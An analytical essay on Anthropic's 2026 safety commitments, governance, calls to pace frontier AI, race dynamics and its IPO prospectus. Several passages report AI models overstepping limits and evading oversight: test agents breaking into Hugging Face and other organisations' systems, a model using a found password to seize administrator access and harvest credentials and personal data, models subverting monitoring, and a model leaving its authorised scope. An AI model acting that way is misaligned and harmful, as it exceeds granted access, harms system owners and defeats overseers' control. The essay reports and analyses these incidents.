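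Anthropic may still have benefited from refusing in a less visible way. Many of its staff joined because of its principles, and its leaders may have feared that some would leave if the company gave in. In that case even a cynical chief executive might have refused, so the refusal would be good evidence about the company as a whole but weaker evidence about the people who run it. I guess that a company that holds these values is about three times as likely to refuse as one that only claims to, which would raise an observer's confidence that Anthropic holds them from 50% to 75%. That makes the refusal better evidence than the restriction on Mythos Preview, from which Anthropic had more obvious ways to benefit.

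OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's, then Anthropic was excluded mainly for defending its limits in public, which is close to what Judge Lin found. If they are looser, OpenAI avoided exclusion by accepting weaker limits. Amodei took the second view in a leaked internal memorandum, calling OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, however, and outsiders would need to compare the wording of the contracts to settle the question.

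### Why Anthropic kept one commitment and not the other

The simplest explanation is that a pause would have cost Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon contract. If a year's pause had let rivals take a fifth of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by August, the company would have lost $13 billion. That is 130 times the most the contract could pay in a year and more than four times the $3 billion in the example above. Anthropic would also have had to keep paying for much of the computing power it had ordered. A company can care about both surveillance and extinction and still be able to afford to lose the contract but not to pause.

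Anthropic would probably say that the difference is effectiveness, since a pause achieves little if others carry on. But refusing the Pentagon's terms also achieves little if others accept them. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI proved him right by the end of the week. If the argument that others would do it anyway justifies building frontier AI, it could equally have justified accepting the Pentagon's terms and trying to be a careful supplier.

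Anthropic seems to have reasoned that some things are wrong to help with even if somebody else will do them. People who refuse to build AI at all reason the same way. The two cases differ because mass surveillance is wrong in itself, whereas a powerful new model might turn out well. Anthropic also gave up much less influence over AI by leaving one contract than it would by no longer building frontier models. Still, the company can't dismiss this principle as naive when critics apply it to building superintelligence, because it has acted on the principle itself.

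The refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop building, because the company gave up one customer but kept training, selling and raising money. Its withdrawal of the pledge is better evidence of whether it would halt a dangerous model than its decision to keep the limits, since only the pledge was about halting.

### Whether Anthropic's governance can bind it

Anthropic has two unusual features that might make its promises harder to break. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

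Anthropic's public benefit status makes it easier for its directors to keep a promise that loses money, but does little to stop them from breaking one. If a shareholder had sued over the lost Pentagon business, the directors could have replied that the law required them to consider more than profit. The law does not, however, compel them to keep any particular promise. Only shareholders who own enough shares can sue them for getting the balance between profit and other interests wrong, so a member of the public who fears that AI will kill her has no claim.

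The Trust could be a stronger check. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because its rivals' models are just as risky, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can't approve the Risk Report alone. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it. The rule therefore covers the argument that Anthropic is most likely to misuse.

However, the board need only consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it could remove that requirement without the Trust's consent. The Trust's power to choose directors gives it some protection. Critics doubt that this is enough, partly because the agreement that sets out investors' rights is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the directors the Trust chooses could dismiss the chief executive. The share sale's voting structure also matters.

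Neither arrangement visibly determined the outcome in February. The board approves changes to the policy, so its members accepted the end of the pause pledge, and nothing outside the company would have prevented Anthropic from conceding to Hegseth. Anthropic's leaders made both choices. That fits Karnofsky's advice not to rely on governance arrangements, though it is a little discouraging given how carefully Anthropic designed its own.

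Version 3.0 also keeps checks similar to those in the previous version. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether the company has followed its own procedures. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and departing employees must remain free to raise safety concerns. These checks make it easier to catch Anthropic breaking its policy, but they don't stop it from openly changing the policy, which is how the pause pledge ended.

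Requiring Anthropic to give notice before weakening its policy would bind the company more tightly. At present Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If a year's notice had been required, the pause pledge would have stayed in force until February 2027, and rivals, governments and Anthropic's own staff would have had that year to respond. Like any binding promise, this rule could force Anthropic to do something harmful after circumstances had changed, but a shorter notice period, or one that the Trust could waive, would solve most of the problem.

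## The September 2026 resignation and the calls to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

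That July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". They complained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Few of them seem to have wanted an immediate halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but do want the companies to be able to pause later.

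### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. In the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he calls this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's chat channels.

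By 13 September the posts had 169 million views. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), that was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts received when he left OpenAI over safety in 2024.

Coxon objected to Anthropic's plan more than to its behaviour. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that growing pressure to race would force people to cut corners. He also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China was giving people a reason to move faster.

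He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have vested after six. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still held shares in OpenAI. By 19 November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi, in *AI #195*. Someone who wanted only attention could have waited two months and had both the attention and the Anthropic shares, so the resignation is good evidence that he believed what he said. (A cold-blooded campaigner might also have waited, and spent the money on the cause.)

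Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead who agreed with him in public, also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, Axios reported. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, added that senior employees tended to be the most worried. According to Nolan, Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both men spoke when their employer was about to sell shares to the public, which makes their remarks more credible than an ordinary company statement. Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

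Coxon and Hubinger disagree mainly about what someone who accepts the danger should do.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days after the resignation, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

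He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

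Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the title was not a promise to stop.

He also explained that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research but less convincing about verification, because evaluators, inspection methods and legal permission for rivals to cooperate don't require a powerful model. According to the July letter, the world still lacked such tools.

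*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Altman later wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". That wording sets no minimum delay, so a company could meet the standard by finishing a model one day later than it otherwise could.

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This differs from Amodei's proposal because a developer could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which was Amodei's first concern.

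Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the two governments that mattered most did not. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given China some grounds for this criticism, since he also wanted to keep advanced chips out of the country and to make sure a slowdown did not let it overtake the United States.

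### The case for leaving, and the case for staying

By the end of November people were arguing about a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name to argue against the strategy. As he defines it, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its rivals do, and its employees should quit even if they work on safety. Coxon's position is milder. He wants American companies to agree on a pace, and possibly on a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He asked other researchers to "call for different conditions". But his resignation is a good starting point for the full argument, which has four parts.

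People are responsible for what they help to do, even if somebody else would do it in their place. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Zvi agrees with much of this in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* and fully rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the evil thing anyway.

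People who stay can reply that they are also responsible for what happens if they leave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully people train the model, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A safety researcher who leaves may therefore make disaster more likely. This reply works much better for Hubinger than for Coxon. Hubinger's job is to find and fix dangerous behaviour, whereas pretraining researchers like Coxon mostly make models more capable, so each man may have made the right choice for the job he had.

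Respected staff also lend a company legitimacy. When well-known safety researchers work there, recruits, investors and officials reasonably infer that it can't be too reckless. The researchers provide this reassurance whether or not their research succeeds, and they can't easily withdraw it while they still work there.

Hubinger did try to take some of it back by saying in a public post that his employer had no adequate plan. But readers of the post would also learn that a well-informed man who sees a chance of more than 10% that everyone dies still works there. A recruit deciding whether to join may find that more persuasive than his criticism.

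Former staff can also have influence from outside. Unlike Rotblat, Coxon was free to say why he was leaving, and he reached a huge audience. According to Singh, Joe Benton, a safety researcher who had left Anthropic shortly before, said the companies were "underinvesting in safety" and planned to work on independent evaluations. If companies do give outside evaluators the same access as employees, people like Benton may be able to inspect frontier models without taking a salary or shares from the developer.

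The counterargument is that insiders can change a model that outsiders can only object to. Public attention also fades, so the tenth researcher to resign will probably not get 169 million views. Even Coxon's influence is unclear. Amodei published his essay four days later, but he cited faster progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons, and Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the subject for weeks. Coxon may have affected the timing and reception of what they said more than its content.

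The last part of the argument is that many people refusing together can achieve what one person can't. Suppose a company has 200 researchers who know how to run its largest training projects. If one resigns, colleagues take over her work, but if 120 resign in the same week, the projects stop because few people anywhere have the skills to replace them. The researchers could sign a pledge that takes effect only when 120 of them have joined. Nobody would lose a job over a resignation that changed nothing, and the people who now say "it's happening anyway" would have a way to stop it.

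The most worried people would sign the pledge first, and many of them work at Anthropic, so a walkout there might stall the company most concerned about safety and leave the others running. To prevent this, the pledge would have to require enough signatures at each of the leading companies. Such a pledge is conceivable, since the July letter had signers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but signing a letter that asks for new tools is a much smaller commitment than giving up a job.

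### Stopping everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide. Because the halt would bind everyone, it avoids the objection that others would carry on. As Zvi explains Yudkowsky's view, alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first try, and AI systems asked to do alignment research will miss something essential. If so, slowing development would only delay disaster.

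Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe building was impossible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi notes that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how the company would find out if it couldn't. Zvi would also like him to say whether he would want a pause that included China. That question is useful because such a pause would remove the first of Amodei's three reasons, leaving only the other two to justify his opposition.

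According to Zvi, Alexander would like a global pause but doubts it will happen, and thinks most of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in scenarios without one. Quitting and denouncing the companies might make a pause more likely but also make the outcome worse if there is no pause.

Some invented numbers show why he and MIRI can disagree about this. Suppose the chance of a global halt is 10%, mass resignations would raise it to 15%, and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if there is a halt. An optimist thinks humanity's chance of surviving without a halt is 75%, or 70% if the most careful staff have left. On his figures, the resignations lower the overall chance of survival from 77% to about 74%. A pessimist thinks the chance without a halt is only 10%, or 8% after the resignations. On her figures, they raise the overall chance from 18.5% to about 21%. The two agree about how politicians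 would react but give opposite advice because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

### Why one company may not slow down alone

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must choose whether to race or slow down. The invented scores below measure how good each outcome is for a company's leaders, counting money, influence and their own safety.

| What the companies do | First version: A's score, B's score | Second version: A's score, B's score |
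|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A slows down, B races | 0, 8 | 0, 4 |
| A races, B slows down | 8, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Both race | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

In the first version, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by slowing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3 each, although they would each get 6 if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison.

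In the second version, the leaders are more afraid of a rushed model, including their own, so winning the race alone is worth only 4. Now A prefers to slow down if it is sure that B will (6 against 4), and to race if it is sure that B will race (2 against 0). If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will slow down, slowing is worth 3.6 on average and racing 3.2. At 40%, slowing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.8. Slowing is the better choice for A only if it thinks the chance that B will slow down is above 50%, so two frightened companies can still race because neither trusts the other to slow down.

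It matters a great deal which version describes the AI industry, but Altman's and Musk's replies to Amodei don't settle it. Leaders in either version would say the same things, because even in the first, each leader gains if his rivals slow down. The first version is easy to believe because so much money is at stake. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. But Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", which sounds much more like the second version.

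Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster in which everyone loses. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (no worse than winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

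Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has 0.7 and its rival 0.5. The leader can then afford this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead ÷ enmity

With an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. If it took more care, the rival could overtake it by taking less. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30% chance of a safe victory. The rival does slightly better by letting the leader win, because it then has a 50% chance of a safe outcome that it values at 0.6.

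In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can each make disaster more likely. The effect of more teams is awkward for anyone who founds an AI company for the sake of safety. The founder can reply that the model treats safety purely as a disadvantage. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If caution attracts good staff, it is less of a disadvantage than the model assumes.

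More surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety work it must skip to catch up. Amodei's embedded evaluators would therefore help most if they told rivals that a company was keeping its safety promises without revealing how good its next model was.

### What a conditional promise achieves

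In its June offer, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as quoted in Lawfare. In the second version of the table, such a promise could solve the problem. If both companies make it and each can check on the other, both can be confident enough to slow down.

In the first version, checking is not enough, because A would still rather race after confirming that B has slowed down. But a promise that A could not break would work. If A must race when B races and slow down when B does, B can no longer get 8 by racing alone. B gets 6 if it slows down and 3 if it races, so it slows down. Someone would have to enforce the promise, probably a government.

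No one enforces Anthropic's offer, and "expect" is a weaker word than "promise". The offer can also serve as an excuse for not slowing down, because two companies can each sincerely offer to slow down if the other does, then wait for each other for years. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, was suspicious from the start. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

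One way to judge whether a company's conditional offer to pause is sincere or an excuse is to check whether the company is making the condition easier to meet. It could specify which developers count as near the frontier and what evidence would satisfy it, and open itself to inspection before anyone else does. It could also ask governments for legal cover, since Lawfare notes that a joint pause might violate antitrust law. A company that does none of this probably doesn't mind if the condition is never met.

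An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four arrangements, from weakest to strongest. In the first, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree with each other to pause under certain conditions. In the third, participating companies have their models tested by a single auditor, and they all pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. Anthropic's June offer is closest to the second, but there is no agreement between companies.

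OpenAI set a different condition in June, arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This view is respectable, but it also suits a company that would like to keep going until Congress acts. By September Altman was saying that companies should start coordinating without waiting for legislation, which was a real concession because it removed one of OpenAI's reasons for waiting.

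### What the companies did by December

Both companies paused some training after the summer's incidents. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

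OpenAI deserves some credit for shelving a finished product just before launch, since doing that loses a company sales. But it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so its customers waited only weeks for something better. This looks like a company fixing a faulty product, which is good practice but not quite what Amodei meant by pacing.

Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 that autumn. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no particular incident had triggered the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

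Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay uses up nearly half of its lead. Anthropic had not promised this much, since the policy that replaced its pause pledge requires no delay while a careless rival is close behind. The delay is therefore the best evidence so far that Anthropic will sometimes slow down alone.

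But Anthropic chose a good time for the delay, just after releasing a model that was at least level with OpenAI's best. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's price proves little, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. The delay may turn out to have a hidden benefit for Anthropic, which would make it weaker evidence of the company's sincerity.

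Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model to make future ones more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Häggström harshly criticized the difference between the two waiting periods. He assumed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control and calculated that Anthropic's rule would delay this by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

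On the same assumption, the proposed law would provide 360 to 540 extra days, close to the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's rule would provide less than a quarter of a year. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Anthropic accurately calls the 14 days an experiment and a first step, but they are not yet enough to do what Amodei says the world needs.

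Both companies have started to admit outside evaluators, but Zvi says they are not providing the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This may be the most serious shortfall, because evaluators who can't see how a company trains its models can't tell its rivals whether it has slowed down. The conditional promises then remain as hard to satisfy as before.

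Google shows the least sign of pacing, although Hassabis endorsed the idea. Between mid-October and 18 November it released four Gemini 4 models. In September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google may have slowed its research despite these frequent releases, but it has not announced anything like Anthropic's delay.

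### Those who reject the warnings

Andrew Ng said in September that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable. His advice to focus on practical engineering and better tests would also make sense to someone who believed the warnings. His teaching company and his fund for AI start-ups would lose business if people grew afraid of AI or if regulation made AI companies harder to start.

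Steve Eisman, an investor who profited from the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the companies are trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation" because nothing else protects them from competitors. His theory fits some kinds of regulation better than it fits Amodei's waiting period, which a company looking for protection would be unlikely to ask for. The waiting period would hurt whichever company had the most advanced model most, since it would have to stop using that model for research while its rivals caught up.

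Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a better version of the objection: large companies will write the rules whatever their motives, because they can afford the lawyers. He also points out that Amodei says nothing about aligning the officials who would control AI, though he says a great deal about aligning AI itself. Le Pogam has a stake too, since he is a founder who might one day have to follow the rules. Neither his worry nor Eisman's suspicion bears on whether the AI is dangerous.

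Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, is hardly a defender of the industry. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable, that companies exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI, and that governments should regulate the companies more strictly. If he is right about the models, self-improving superintelligence is further away than Coxon thinks, which is a reason to doubt the forecast of extinction. But the summer's incidents suggest that AI can do damage because it is unreliable, so his argument is little reason to worry less about AI overall.

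Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that safety is "an engineering problem, not a legal one" and that companies can move quickly and pause when a system is unsafe. A general slowdown would probably cost Nvidia more than it would cost any AI developer. He also assumes that a company will pause when it needs to, even if its rivals are gaining on it, and the first version of the table shows why it might not.

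Mark Zuckerberg said that competition and liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. This is plausible for ordinary harms, because a company that expects to pay for damage will try to prevent it, but the argument fails for the largest harms. If a company worth $2 trillion causes an accident that does $5 trillion of damage, the other $3 trillion falls on everyone else, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Meta is also trying to catch up with the leaders, and a common limit on the pace of development might make that harder if it applied to every large developer. Meta's interest in reassurance is therefore at least as strong as Anthropic's interest in alarm, though Wang still issued his own warning.

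## Existential risk in Anthropic's share offering

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, in which it had to describe the dangers of AI to potential investors. The risk factors section, which lists what could harm the investment, filled 93 of the 335 pages. When SpaceX went public in June, its risk factors filled 38 of more than 250 pages, according to an Associated Press report in Mint.

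Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as Meta's. But Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers and poses no obvious existential risk, used 50,400 words, so length is a poor measure of how dangerous a company considers its technology.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that advanced AI without enough safeguards could be catastrophic for humanity, particularly if people misuse, copy or weaponise it, or let it run with a high degree of autonomy. It also says that AI could lead to new bioweapons and "destabilize the geopolitical order", as quoted in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

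The passages on misaligned models are more specific. Anthropic writes that its models "have become better able to circumvent" the systems that check their behaviour, and that it has documented cases of models manipulating or subverting monitoring, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). It also warns that, because it uses its models to develop new ones, flaws could pass from one generation to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports.

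Some of this had already happened. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

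The company also writes that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers normally charge more for riskier conduct, which gives a company a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. If no insurer can cover such an incident, the company loses that incentive. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that competition and liability already make companies careful enough.

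Anthropic lists its leaders' outspokenness as a risk to the business. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, says the company told investors that its executives' statements and values had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators. It feared investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect its staff. Among the executives, Amodei has most often provoked that criticism with his warnings, so his reputation is now partly a risk to shareholders. The Pentagon dispute had already shown that this risk was real. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company listed such government actions as a possible cause of material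 revenue losses. Even if fear sells Anthropic's products, the company thought investors should know that it could also hurt the business.

### Why a cynical company would write the same warnings

A prospectus lists risk factors so that people know what could go wrong before they buy. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a prospectus leaves out a required fact that a reasonable investor would consider important. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

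If Anthropic had said nothing about misaligned models and an incident involving one later cut its share price from the $83 offering price to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion on the roughly 980 million shares sold. A few pages of warnings remove much of that legal risk at almost no cost. A company can also mislead investors by presenting something as a mere possibility when it has already happened, which is a good reason to disclose the four break-ins as well as the chance of another.

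An insincere company with competent lawyers would therefore write most of these passages too. If 99% of sincere companies and 95% of insincere ones would include them, reading them should raise an observer's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to about 51%.

The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that the prospectus deserves more weight than this, because Anthropic had talked about existential risk for five years with little at stake, whereas it is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. That is true, but companies are mostly held liable for saying too little about a danger and hardly ever for saying too much. The liability therefore adds more credibility to Anthropic's reassurances than to its warnings. For example, shareholders could sue if its statement that it found no evidence of models pursuing goals of their own proved false.

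Anthropic had slightly less legal reason to disclose the risk of extinction than other risks, because nobody would be left to sue. It probably had to mention extinction anyway, because its own people had discussed it so publicly that leaving it out would have looked like concealment. At a conference in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would word it.

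### Where the prospectus goes beyond legal caution

Anthropic's founders voluntarily wrote a letter to prospective shareholders about their own values. In it they say that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and they present the offering as a step towards reducing those dangers. By this reasoning, which extends the case for steering, a careful company needs capital to stay at the frontier, so buying a share helps to make AI safer.

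This comes closer to advertising than anything in the risk factors, because it gives a worried investor a reason to buy. Its last step is the weakest, because Anthropic does not need a share sale to pay for safety research. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic might need the sale to keep buying computing power as fast as its rivals do, but that helps safety only if staying at the frontier does. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, described the offering to CBS News as a request to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety might fall behind.

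The founders also say in the letter that several partners advised them never to let the company be worth a dollar more than it really was. Few founders repeat such advice while selling shares. Anthropic's founders may genuinely want to discourage a bubble, but repeating the advice also reassures buyers that the price is fair.

Anthropic's prospectus says that the company's success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures. According to Zvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it does not. This is compatible with Amodei's September call to slow down if every company does so together. Zvi notes that the prospectus supports pacing only on that condition, apart from the outside evaluators Anthropic had already promised. But Anthropic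 has now told its shareholders that falling behind in self-improvement would badly damage their investment, and they can cite that passage in a complaint if it ever slows down alone.

### What investors, customers and the public heard

Anthropic made the danger less vivid in its prospectus than elsewhere, the opposite of what one would expect if it used fear to sell shares. Amodei had publicly put the probability at one in four. According to Newsbeast, the company told investors that researchers and policymakers had warned of catastrophe, which makes the warning sound like someone else's opinion. Zvi thinks the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

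Mills, by contrast, calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Both assessments are reasonable, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but milder than Anthropic's usual warnings about AI.

To win business customers, the company instead stresses how careful it is, and it told investors about its strict guardrails against misuse and its programmes for giving trusted users more access, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In the prospectus, Anthropic also commits $200 million to working with governments on AI's effects on the economy and society. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei called the development of AI an experiment and said Anthropic was trying to put guardrails on it. The company also told investors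 that the guardrails might fail. The term "Company Purpose", defined as the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, appears 42 times in the prospectus, but the company says it cannot assure anyone that it will achieve that purpose, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

None of this amounts to telling one audience that AI is safe and another that it is deadly. The muted tone counts against the theory that Anthropic talks about extinction to attract capital, since the company toned the subject down when it had the attention of investors worldwide. The tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because lawyers usually tone down such documents.

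### A record sale and its many possible explanations

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion. The next day they opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offer price, though anyone who bought at the opening had lost about 13% by the evening. Had Anthropic sold the same shares at the closing price, it would have raised nearly $14 billion more. (Whether this was the largest offering on record depends on how one counts SpaceX's. Hindustan Times gives $75 billion for it and the Los Angeles Times about $86 billion.)

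The sale does not show that investors liked the warnings, or even that they did not mind them, because there was no identical sale without the warnings to compare it with. Investors had plenty of other reasons to buy. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Third-quarter revenue alone was $16.8 billion. Growth like that could hide a large effect of the warnings in either direction.

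Apparent evidence that the warnings did harm has the same problem. In August, several of Anthropic's backers expected a valuation of at least $2 trillion. Reporters saw a draft of the prospectus in late September, and by late October existing investors expected between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The risk factors are only one possible explanation for the fall. The Irish Times notes that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had dropped just over 7% since 6 October, and Anthropic's growth had also slowed in the third quarter.

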